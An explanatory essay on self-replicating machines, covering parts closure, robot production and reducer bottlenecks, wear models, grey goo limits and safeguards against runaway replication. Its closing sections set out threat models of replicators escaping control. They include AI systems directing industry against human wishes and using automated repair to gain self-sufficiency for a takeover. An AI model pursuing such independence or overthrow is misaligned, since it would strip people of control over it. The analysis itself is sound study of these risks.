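He starts with purification. Digging up rock is easy compared with concentrating the useful elements in it. Factories on Earth do this with gravity, water and air, for example by letting heavy grains sink or floating minerals to the surface on bubbles. An asteroid has almost no gravity, and it has no liquid water or air. Magnets and electric fields might work instead, but nobody has shown this on an industrial scale, and fine, clinging dust makes it harder.

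Turning concentrated ore into metal is difficult too. It takes carbon or hydrogen to remove the oxygen, and furnaces with linings that survive the heat. The linings, which in NASA's design are alumina (an oxide of aluminium), are themselves made in a furnace. A seed factory could bring its first furnace from Earth, but that furnace would have to produce new linings faster than the old ones wore out. Marinko knows of no study that has followed such a loop through every process, with all the quantities.

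According to NASA's appendix, the factory would need several alloys of iron and aluminium, each containing specific small amounts of other elements, which can be scarce. To make a kilogram of steel with 0.5% carbon, it would have to extract the carbon from about 50 kilograms of average lunar soil. It couldn't cast titanium, because molten titanium attacks every known lining.

Marinko considers the last few percent of parts the hardest, and his best example is wire insulation. Nearly all of it is plastic, which depends on the petrochemical industry. Glass and ceramic insulation is heavier and more brittle, and putting it on fine wire takes completely different equipment. NASA's team planned to wrap wires in threads of spun basalt, a volcanic rock. That might work for thick cables, but the tightly packed coils of a small motor leave little room for it, and coils held back Ellery's motor.

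NASA's team aimed for 100% closure. The 90 to 96% he attributes to their study came from earlier studies. If anything, the correction helps his case, because it means the team claimed more without listing the parts.

Finally, Marinko points out that machines age. A probe might travel for tens of thousands of years, while the longest experience with spacecraft is about 50 years. Over such long periods, radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change, and tiny metal whiskers can grow and cause short circuits. Aging would be much less of a problem for a factory that copied itself every year. But it would still need spare parts, so if it relied on imported chips, it would need them for repairs even after it stopped growing.

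Readers of his essay replied that carbon compounds, which are common on certain asteroids, would help with plastics, and that a spinning structure could replace gravity. One reader knew a chemist who thought that furnace linings for space could be ready within a decade or two, but considered chip manufacture by far the biggest obstacle. Freitas and Merkle also cite a 1980 study, according to which automated plants could very probably extract 99% pure elements from lunar soil. That may be pure enough for many metal parts, but chips need far purer materials.

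Much of Marinko's argument about purification does not apply on Earth, which has rich ores, water and air, but his argument about chips, bearings and insulation applies everywhere.

### Simpler machines or a larger system

One option is to redesign the machine so that it doesn't need the parts that are hard to make. Aluminium can replace copper, ferrite can replace neodymium, and vacuum tubes can replace chips. This works well for motors and frames, where the main drawback is extra weight.

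Vacuum tubes work less well for computers. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had about 18,000 tubes and filled a large room, yet it could do far less than the cheap controller in a seal robot. NASA's team estimated that its seed factory would need about 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes. Magnetic tape could store much of that, but a processor made of tubes couldn't run anything like modern AI. Operators on Earth could direct the factory by radio, but it would then give up information closure to gain parts closure. That could be sensible for a lunar base, but it defeats the purpose of a population of machines that is supposed to run without people.

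Another reply is to make the system larger. Binder, for example, treats all of industry as the replicator. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman, an earlier writer on the subject, who cites American factories as proof that such a system can reproduce itself. His example isn't quite right, because the United States imports many parts, including advanced chips. The world economy can reproduce itself, as long as people run it.

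A single large site falls well short of making all its own parts. Ford began building its River Rouge complex near Detroit in 1918. The complex took in ore, coal and limestone, made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines, and sent out finished cars. According to Freitas and Merkle, it made almost everything that went into those cars. But to copy itself, River Rouge would also have had to make its own presses, furnaces and railway.

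Freitas and Merkle suggest that machines built at the scale of atoms could avoid the problem. They describe a proposed robot arm made of about 4 million atoms, with only 50 or so parts. If it could place a million atoms a second, it could handle its own mass in about four seconds, without needing a chip plant thousands of times heavier than its product. But nobody has built the arm, so we can infer little from this calculation about what factories could do soon.

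The proposals therefore differ enormously in size:

| Position | Size of the replicating system | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Ellery's simplified factory | 10 tonnes | A printed motor and a trial controller |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | A design without a full parts list |
| Freitas's earlier interstellar probe | 433 tonnes | A design |
| Marinko's objection | Perhaps too large to launch; he gives no figure | An argument from industrial experience |
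| Industry as a whole | Something close to the world economy | A working system that depends on people |

The 10-tonne figure comes from Ellery (2021), *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread*, where he estimates that launching such a factory to the Moon would cost $7.5 billion. He started by assuming this mass rather than adding up the parts. At the other end of the table, the kind of economy Cotra has in mind could be much smaller than today's because it would make only what machines need.

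NASA's team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. For now, the large system is much more plausible than the small ones, because its factories already make nearly every part. A complete parts list for even one simple design, with the process and tools needed to make each part, would be better evidence than another estimate of total mass. Compiling it would take tens of thousands of hours, or a few years for ten people, and would cost very little compared with the launch.

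## How fast could a machine population double?

A machine population that buys some of its parts can grow only as fast as its suppliers deliver them, and its first members have to come from factories that exist today. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022. Epoch AI published their figures in April:

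| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

People run the factories that make all of these, so the last column measures how fast an industry is growing, not how fast machines copy themselves.

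### The humanoid trend

The six-month doubling time is weak evidence about future growth because humanoid makers started from almost nothing. A few new workshops can take an industry from hundreds of robots to thousands, but going from 500,000 to a million requires large factories and a large supply chain. Most buyers also wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and that demand may run out long before demand for useful labour. If output kept doubling every six months, it would grow from 16,000 robots a year to about 65 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière consider the quadruped trend more reliable, since quadrupeds already inspect and guard sites, and Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600.

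The humanoid trend has roughly held so far. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected more than 50,000 for the year. By the end of September the firm's count had passed 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the year ends at 50,000, output will have tripled since 2025, doubling about every seven months.

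But the counts differ a lot. For the same six months, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a count of 19,100 robots worldwide from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report of more than 40,000 from China alone. Comparing a low count for 2025 with a high one for 2026 would show much faster growth than any consistent count has shown. Smart Analytics Global also expects growth to slow. Its forecast of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030 implies that output will double only about every 16 months.

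The firms also disagree about what the robots are used for. Counterpoint attributes more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think*. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. They may be classifying the same robots differently, because much of the recent growth came from robots that greet and guide visitors in parks and shops, which is commercial work but doesn't help make more robots.

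### Yearly output and working machines

Yearly output and the number of working machines can grow at very different rates. If a factory makes 100,000 robots every year and none wear out, the number of working robots doubles in the second year and again by the end of the fourth, even though output stays constant. In an old industry, output can double while the number of working machines grows only slowly.

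Most industrial robots are arms. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and that the number in operation rose by 9% to 5 million. The population therefore grew by about 410,000, so about 190,000 older robots dropped out of the count. At 9% a year, the population takes eight years to double. If factories had installed twice as many robots, 1.2 million, and still lost about 190,000, the population would have grown by about 22%.

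Nearly all humanoid robots are new, so for now their number is growing about as fast as production. These growth rates will diverge when production slows or the first large batches wear out.

### How quickly factories can respond

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to do most manual work. Buyers would want far more of them than existing factories could make. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. With unlimited money, building a robot factory in China might take six to nine months, although 10 to 12 is more usual, and most Western countries need two years or more. Converting a car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. Elon Musk, who is converting one in California to make Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, called replacing a production line in four months "an insanely fast speed", according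 to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Growth Warning* (2026).

Factory size is less of an obstacle. Denain and Rivière estimate from one manufacturer's plans that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, close to the figure for cars. Ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres), or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, a small workforce for a product in such demand.

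To estimate how fast output could grow after a sudden rise in demand, Denain and Rivière looked mainly at wars. The first two columns of numbers show how much yearly output multiplied before and after demand jumped, and the last divides one by the other:

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
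| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable cases. Quadruped output already grows about 2.3-fold a year, so it would grow three- to fivefold and double every five to eight months. For arms, wheeled robots and drones, they give 10 to 16 months. (Arms grow so slowly today that the smaller speed-up would leave them nearer 20.)

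These comparisons show that industry can increase production of complicated products very quickly, but much of the wartime growth came from converting existing factories, as when American car makers switched to military vehicles. Conversion allows a fast start, but the supply of factories to convert is limited, and a machine population that kept doubling would have to keep building new factories. Synthetic rubber had hardly any existing industry to convert, and building one took four years even with ample government money.

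### Output by 2030

Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world is making humanoids at a rate of about 200,000 a year. Wartime growth would raise that to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their final estimate is lower, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for parts:

| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Output doubles about every |
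|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 9–12 months |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if everything expands on schedule | 6–8 months |
| Above 15 million | Would need unusual luck | Less than 6 months |

The last column is calculated from the starting rate of 200,000. Most of these times are shorter than the doubling time of about a year that Davidson and Hadshar expect from fully automated factories. But they describe the output of one small industry that uses inputs from all the others, and it can expand for a while without the others growing.

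The report largely leaves out robots that build robots. It assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and it doesn't model what very capable AI might do if it ran them. Denain and Rivière expect robot labour to speed up production after the first few waves. Robot labour contributes little at present. A video from the humanoid maker 1X shows its Neo robots helping on the line where other Neos are made, but TechRadar's *They're building each other* also describes "a legion of workers" doing the assembly. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, predicts that within two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its own kind.

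Such a robot would save labour at a stage that is already fast. According to Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China*, one Chinese line completes a humanoid every 30 minutes, or about 10,000 a year. Fifty such lines would make half a million a year, which would exhaust the world's supply of one type of gearbox.

### One imported part

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a gearbox that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 of them. In the design that Denain and Rivière use, six are planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the thighs. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million of these a year:

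3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This is the most robots the world could build if every planetary reducer went into them, no matter how many robots were available to do the assembly. It is about 30 times the output of 2025, so the supply of reducers isn't limiting production yet.

The effect on a growing population is dramatic. Suppose 100,000 humanoids each build one copy a year, nothing wears out, and reducers are the only part they can't make:

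| Year | Robots with unlimited reducers | Robots with 3 million reducers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 1.3 million |
| 6 | 6.4 million | 2.3 million |
| 8 | 25.6 million | 3.3 million |
| 10 | 102.4 million | 4.3 million |

The shortage has no effect for the first three years. In the fourth, the robots could build 800,000 copies but have reducers for only 500,000. From then on the population grows by 500,000 a year, however fast the robots can assemble copies, so each doubling takes longer. Growing from 1.3 million to 2.6 million takes 2.6 years, and the next doubling takes 5.2 years.

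Growth speeds up again only when reducer production expands. If suppliers doubled production every two years, the population would eventually double every two years as well. A population that made its own reducers would avoid this limit, but it would also have to make the machines that cut the gears.

Expanding the supply of reducers seems feasible, because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider a doubling by 2028 and a fourfold increase by 2030 reasonable minimums. If demand jumped, they think 10 to 30 times today's output is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

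Industry forecasts show a similar trend. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese shipments of another kind of reducer for robots, the strain wave or harmonic reducer, will rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030, doubling about every 15 months. One Shanghai company sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expected to ship more than a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). But the 2026 figure is a sales forecast from a trade fair, and joints are useful only if the makers of every other part keep up.

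With enough planetary reducers, other parts would soon become scarce. Each robot needs four cycloidal reducers, so a supply of two million a year would also limit production to 500,000 robots a year. Strain wave reducers would limit it to about a million, and torque sensors and precise position sensors to about 1.25 million. Better hands would lower some of these limits. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers a humanoid needs, or more. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful.

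ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Tesla began producing Optimus in October 2026 and that Musk wants to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027. If each Optimus used as many planetary reducers as Denain and Rivière's model robot, Tesla alone would need twice as many reducers as the world makes. Optimus also has about 10,000 unique parts with no existing supply chain. Musk was more cautious in July, when he said that output would rise only as fast as the worst of these parts allowed, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk admet qu'Optimus est le produit le plus dur à fabriquer* (2026).

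### Machines that wear out

Worn-out machines slow growth even when parts are plentiful. A simple model treats robots like a living population with births and deaths:

N(t) = N₀ exp((b − d)t)

N₀ is the starting number of robots and t is the time in years. The birth rate b is the number of new robots each existing robot adds per year. The death rate d is the fraction of robots that wear out per year, or one divided by the average working life. The doubling time is 0.69/(b − d), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

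If b is 0.69 and nothing wears out, the population doubles every year. If robots last two years on average, d is 0.5, the difference is only 0.19, and doubling takes about 3.6 years. With a one-year life, d is 1 and the population shrinks. The table compares this birth rate with one twice as high:

| Average working life | b = 0.69 (doubles yearly without wear) | b = 1.39 (doubles every six months without wear) |
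|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Doubles in 1.2 years | Doubles in 0.5 years |
| 5 years | Doubles in 1.4 years | Doubles in 0.6 years |
| 2 years | Doubles in 3.6 years | Doubles in 0.8 years |
| 1 year | Halves in 2.3 years | Doubles in 1.8 years |

The average robot has to add at least one other before it wears out, so at the lower birth rate it must last more than 1.44 years, about 17 months. Wear is more serious when imported parts are limited. If there are only enough reducers for half a million new robots a year, and each robot lasts two years, the population stops growing at a million, because half a million wear out every year and the new robots only replace them.

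Among many simplifications, the model assumes that robots are equally likely to fail at any age. If every robot worked for exactly two years and then stopped, the doubling time would be 2 years rather than 3.6, because most robots in a growing population are young. With a fixed life of one year, the population would still shrink. The age of the population is also why losing about 4% of industrial robots a year doesn't mean that they last 25 years. The robots that leave service now were installed in earlier years, when factories installed fewer.

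The model also assumes that each robot starts copying as soon as its builder begins work on it. If parts and buildings took six months to enter service, a population of robots with a two-year life would need nearly five years to double. The model keeps both rates constant, but real manufacturers would improve their robots and repair some of the broken ones. Repair lowers d, but it also lowers b because it uses labour and spare parts that could have gone into new robots.

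A birth rate of 0.69 is optimistic for today's robots. UBTech says its Walker S2 humanoid does 30 to 50% as much work as a person (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). If the 0.69 figure assumes that robots work at human speed, a robot working at 40% of that speed would have a birth rate of 0.28 and would need to last 3.6 years just to keep the population steady.

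A robot's output depends on how many hours it runs as well as how fast it works. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoids that load parts at a Chinese bearing maker. They take 35 to 40 seconds for a job that a skilled worker does in about 15, and in their first year they ran for around 1,000 hours. If that is the total for all of them, each worked for about 80 hours. Even if each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it was idle for almost 90% of the year.

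Nobody seems to have published how many years a humanoid lasts in hard use. The American manufacturer Reflex wants the wires in its robots to withstand at least 20 million bends. A joint that moved every two seconds, day and night, would reach that number in about 15 months, slightly less than the 17 months needed at the lower birth rate. A robot can keep working after its wires wear out if somebody can replace them cheaply.

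### Mines and power plants

Robots also need metal and electricity, and mines and power plants take much longer to build than robot factories. In an online discussion, one critic of Davidson and Hadshar said that a new mine usually takes more than a decade to go from exploration to a feasible plan, then nearly two years for planning and permits, and another two and a half for construction and starting production. The critic added that if robots made labour cheap, land and materials would become the expensive inputs.

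The reply was that the time it takes to build a mine doesn't set a minimum doubling time for the robot population, because long projects can run in parallel. If a mine takes three years to build and the population doubles every year, the robots will need eight times as many mines in three years. They can start building all of them now, and start twice as many each year as the year before.

This is right, but it requires having seven mines under construction for every one in operation. The robots, steel and machinery tied up in construction produce nothing until the mines open. An established machine economy could probably sustain this, because mining is a small part of total output. Doing the same with power plants would be harder, because in Binder's calculation utilities take years to double for the first time.

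Running projects in parallel also requires somebody to know what the population will need when the projects finish. For a three-year project, that means planning for eight times current demand. For the 14 years or more from exploration to production, it means planning for over 16,000 times current demand, which no investor would do. The reply is therefore convincing for deposits geologists have already found and studied, but much less so for new ones. Robots working day and night could shorten construction, but governments would still decide how long permits take.

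The first few doublings would need few new mines, as a rough estimate from batteries suggests. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. If each humanoid carried 2 kilowatt-hours, making 10 million humanoids a year would use 1% of that output, and humanoid production would have to double six or seven more times to use all of it. At one doubling a year, mining companies would have time to respond, provided they believed early on that the growth would continue.

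### What would change the estimate

Working life would probably affect the estimate most, at least while robots wear out quickly. With b at 0.69, extending the average life from 1.6 years to 2.5 cuts the doubling time from about ten years to 2.4. Extending it from 10 years to 20 makes almost no difference. A manufacturer could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing how long its robots ran in ordinary factory work before failing and how many hours of repair they needed.

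The birth rate is just as uncertain, and shipment figures don't measure it. Measuring it would require finding out how much of the work robots do without help, both in robot factories and in their suppliers' factories. That share currently appears small, and most of it comes from ordinary machine tools and arms that people program.

For the next few years, figures for the yearly output of planetary and cycloidal reducers would be more informative than another count of humanoids. Denain and Rivière warn that public data on several robot components are scarce and that real production may be higher than they estimate. If manufacturers already make 6 million planetary and 4 million cycloidal reducers a year, both estimated limits would rise to a million humanoids a year without any new factories.

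## Could a self-replicating population escape control?

A machine population is under control if people can stop its growth when they want to. A shortage of gearboxes would slow growth but wouldn't give people that control, because suppliers would be working to end the shortage. People could lose the ability to stop growth in three different ways, all of which are called "runaway". Free-living replicators would get their materials and energy from the environment, with no factory or owner. An automated industry might keep growing because its owners or their governments kept expanding it. AI systems might also direct industry against human wishes.

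The four premises of the runaway argument mean something different in each case:

| Premise | Free-living replicators | Industry expanded by its owners | AI directing industry against human wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copying | A tiny machine makes all its own parts. Unmet | Industry runs without workers. Unmet | The same, unless AI can get people to do the remaining work. Unmet |
| Materials and energy | The machines find both in the wild. Unmet | Mines and power stations keep up. Probably possible for the first few doublings | The same |
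| Copies outpace losses | Unmet, as no such machine exists | Unmet without human repair | Unmet without human repair |
| No effective limit | People can't destroy the machines fast enough. Untested | Nobody able to stop the growth wants to. Plausible | People try to stop it and fail. Disputed |

### Grey goo and its limits

The fear of free-living replicators goes back to *Engines of Creation* (1986) by Eric Drexler, an American engineer who popularised the idea of building things molecule by molecule. He imagined artificial "bacteria" that would outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days, perhaps after a laboratory accident. People soon called this scenario "grey goo".

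*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first detailed attempt to work out what would limit such machines. Ecophagy means eating the environment. The smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of these machines. Starting from a single machine, reaching that mass would take 109 doublings, or about three hours at 100 seconds each.

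The machines would consume living things because these contain both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock is only about 0.03% carbon, compared with 23% for living matter, and has very little energy a machine could use.

Distance is one of several things that would slow the spread of self-replicating machines. Machines drifting on the wind from a single laboratory would need about a month to spread around the world. If somebody released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites, they would need only six hours, so distance protects much better against an accident than against an attack.

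Another limit is the supply of scarce elements. Published designs for molecular machinery contain up to 8% sulphur, while living matter contains about 0.2%. A machine that had to wait for enough sulphur could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, or more than an hour instead of 100 seconds. A designer might be able to reduce the need for sulphur, though, so this limit may not hold.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. The Earth gets rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more. If the final doubling releases heat E, the shortest time it can take without exceeding a surface temperature T is

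t = E / (P_T − P_S)

where P_T is the power the Earth radiates at that temperature and P_S is the power it absorbs from the Sun. Freitas assumes 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram and applies this to all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so E is 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth that was 4°C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more, roughly a thousand times all human power generation when he wrote. Dividing one by the other gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months.

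More efficient machines would weaken this limit in proportion:

| Waste heat per kilogram | Last doubling with 4°C of warming | Last doubling if the Earth's surface reaches 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 19 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Above 100°C, the water in living things boils and the machines start to destroy their own food. Plants and other photosynthesisers use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture. Freitas expects early machines to do little better than the enzymes in living cells, which have had billions of years to become efficient. Drexler has calculated that 0.1 megajoules may be possible in theory, but nobody has a design that achieves it.

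His estimate of about 20 months for the whole process is rough. By his own reasoning, it covers only the last doubling. When heat limits growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so all the earlier doublings together take about as long as the last, bringing the total to just over three years. But he also counts heat for every kilogram of living matter, although less than a quarter of it would become machines. Counting heat only for the machines built in the last doubling cuts the total to between four and five months. People would still notice 4°C of warming, which is a huge amount.

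Replicators could avoid detection by growing slowly, but then plants would have time to grow back. To outpace this regrowth, the replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year.

Freitas concludes that every scenario he examined appears to allow early detection. That conclusion is weakest for "grey dust", machines that float in the air, build themselves from its gases, and run on sunlight. Their growth slows once they shade one another, after they have used well under 1% of the carbon in the air. Existing instruments could detect the machines once they dimmed the Sun by roughly 1%, but the machines would cover the whole sky only about three and a half hours later. Dust monitors might detect them much earlier if someone developed and installed suitable ones.

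It isn't clear that anyone could build grey dust. The machines would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because air contains only traces of other useful elements. In a mailing-list reply, Finney (2000) called this questionable, since most fairly large designs at the time also used heavier atoms. Freitas himself says it would be very difficult.

Early warning is useful only if people can act on it. Robert Freitas's proposed defence against grey dust is a fleet of nanorobots that can't copy themselves, launched from a million sites to sweep the air with fine nets. Building the fleet would require technology as advanced as the grey dust itself. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted researchers to give up such technologies, thought a defence of this kind was too dangerous to use.

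Freitas thinks the highest near-term risk could come from simple replicators that feed on one uniform, energy-rich material, such as road asphalt or tyre rubber. The world's roads contain about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt, and traffic would spread the machines. These replicators would be easier to design than ones that consume living things, but they are still far beyond anything engineers have built.

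### Manufacturing without free-living machines

By 2004 Drexler had changed his emphasis. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that can function on their own. A factory could contain vast numbers of tiny machine tools, fixed in place and supplied with simple chemicals. It could build a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but its tools would stop working if someone removed them.

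According to a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, grey goo would have to combine five abilities in one small package: moving around, protecting itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carrying and reading its own plans, breaking down whatever it finds, and building copies. Factory tools need only to build, and the other four abilities would make them bigger and more complicated without making the factory more productive.

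*On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* discusses the suspicion that researchers dropped free-living replicators mainly for political reasons and would still need them to fight malicious ones. It replies that there were also sound engineering reasons to drop them. That seems right, since a factory designer has no use for a machine that can survive outside the factory. For the same reason, nobody is likely to build grey goo by accident while making something else.

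Somebody might still build grey goo on purpose. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw almost no military or commercial value in it, but thought it could be used for blackmail or attract the sort of people who release computer viruses. Freitas and Merkle accept that someone could make a dangerous replicator even if safe designs exist. They want to ban the most dangerous kinds and regulate the rest more lightly, much as governments regulate fireworks less strictly than nuclear weapons.

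### Four safeguards and how they could fail

The simplest safeguard is to make a replicating system depend on a part it can't make. Freitas and Merkle describe a system in which one tiny robotic arm builds others on a facing surface, and the number of arms doubles repeatedly. The arms are built from parts made elsewhere, and their power and control signals also come from outside. If deliveries of parts stop, the population stops growing once the stock runs out. The existing machines may keep working for years after that, until they need spares.

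This protection fails if someone else makes the part or finds a substitute. Many designers also want to eliminate imported parts, because supplying a lunar factory with chips from Earth is expensive. Engineers such as Ellery are working on this, and the closer they get to full closure, the fewer parts anyone can withhold to stop a factory.

Another option is to keep the instructions outside the machines, instead of having each replicator carry its own description as in von Neumann's scheme. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a central computer sends each instruction to many simple constructors at once. None of them stores the plan, so a constructor that gets lost can't do anything by itself. The operator can also switch all of them to a new product at any time.

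Leaving out the memory once had the added benefit of making the machines simpler. According to *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, a set of personal notes, concern about program size may seem quaint when a cheap computer has a gigabyte of memory, but it could matter again for extremely small robots. A person-sized robot could easily store the plan, so safety would be the main reason to leave it out.

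Broadcasting protects against machines that act without orders, but an intruder who took over the transmitter would control every constructor. In a robot swarm, each robot carries its own program, so there is no transmitter for an intruder to take over or for people to switch off. People would need another way to stop a replicating swarm.

A third safeguard limits the number of copies. Suppose each machine has a counter that starts at ten and falls by one whenever it copies itself, and the copy starts with the parent's new number. One machine can then become at most 1,024. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) bases this idea on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. In most human cells, telomeres get shorter with each division, and the cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions. A limit of 50 would be far too high for machines, because 50 doublings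 turn one machine into about 10¹⁵.

Cancer cells can switch on an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, which lets them keep dividing, and Ellery concludes that machine counters could fail in a similar way. If the chance of a broken counter is one in a million per copy, a population limited to 20 doublings has about a 65% chance of producing at least one machine with a broken counter. That machine's descendants would keep multiplying after the others stopped. A second counter would greatly reduce the risk, but only if the same fault couldn't disable both.

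### Why copying errors don't amount to evolution

The fourth safeguard is to prevent machines from passing on changes. Otherwise natural selection would favour any change that helped them multiply, including one that disabled the other safeguards.

According to Freitas and Merkle, machines can evolve only if they multiply, their offspring resemble them, and some differences are inherited. Those differences must also affect how well the machines survive or how many copies they make, so errors alone aren't enough. If a robot is built with a crooked arm but passes on the correct plan, its offspring normally have straight arms. If the plan itself contains an error, the most likely result is a machine that doesn't work.

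Living things tolerate small changes relatively well because they evolved through a long series of small changes. Engineers make large jumps between designs and rely on precise patterns that break easily. Changing one random number in the plans for a gearbox is much more likely to jam it than to improve it.

But in a large population, even very rare events happen. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has an error in its plan, one in 10,000 of those errors leaves a working machine, and one in 100 of those machines copies itself faster. With these invented figures, one copy in a billion is an improvement. A thousand machines would almost certainly not produce one, but a population that doubled 30 times would probably produce one by the end.

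Machines could check their plans before using them. A checksum is a number calculated from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does, so a machine could refuse to build from a plan whose checksum was wrong. But Freitas and Merkle cite Phoenix's warning that machines could inherit some faults without any change to the plan. A badly made robot arm might tend to build arms with the same fault. A checksum wouldn't detect this, so somebody would also have to inspect the finished machines.

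Preventing evolution isn't the same as preventing runaway growth. Machines that copied themselves perfectly for ever could outgrow control without changing at all.

### An industry that nobody wants to stop

Manufacturers would lose almost nothing from a ban on free-living replicators, because they have no use for them. They would lose more from a ban on automated factories that build more factories, whose value comes from their ability to multiply.

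Binder argues that this makes restraint unstable. If one American state banned the robots, factories would go to the next state and make it rich. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industry. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from developing or importing the technology, and the temptation would never go away. He concludes that somebody would allow the robots.

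He also expects owners to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals, though by his estimate an economy that reinvested only half would still double every 20 months. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production and possibly four times the weapons.

The lead would probably be much smaller at first. In his own model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time. At that rate, a country would generate about 1.4 times as much electricity after two years, not four times. Rivals would have some time to respond if a country broke an agreement, and the prospect of a response might discourage it from trying.

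Breaking an agreement secretly would also be hard. Mines, power stations and factories are visible from space, and the first ones would need chips and gearboxes from a few suppliers. Governments have limited nuclear weapons to a handful of countries, partly through treaties and inspections. The comparison isn't perfect, because automated factories would make a country rich and nuclear weapons don't. Binder's argument shows that a ban would be under constant pressure, but it is less convincing as proof that every ban would fail, particularly one that only had to slow growth for a few years.

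An owner who keeps expanding a factory still controls it and could stop at any time, but other people may have no say. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. A government with an automated economy and army would need neither, and might treat its people as some oil-rich governments do, even if every machine followed its instructions.

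### AI in charge of the factories

The third scenario begins with AI systems that don't do what their owners want. Davidson and Hadshar claim that, all else equal, faster industrial growth would allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. As long as robots and power lines depend on people for repairs, an AI system that got rid of those people would soon stop working. If machines did all the repairs, the system would have the self-sufficiency that Cotra describes.

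Faster growth would bring that point closer. If a takeover required 1,000 times as much automated industry as the first robot factories provide, ten doublings would be enough. That would take ten years if industry doubled every year, or 30 years if it doubled every three years. More industry would also provide more chips and electricity for AI, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to speed up AI progress.

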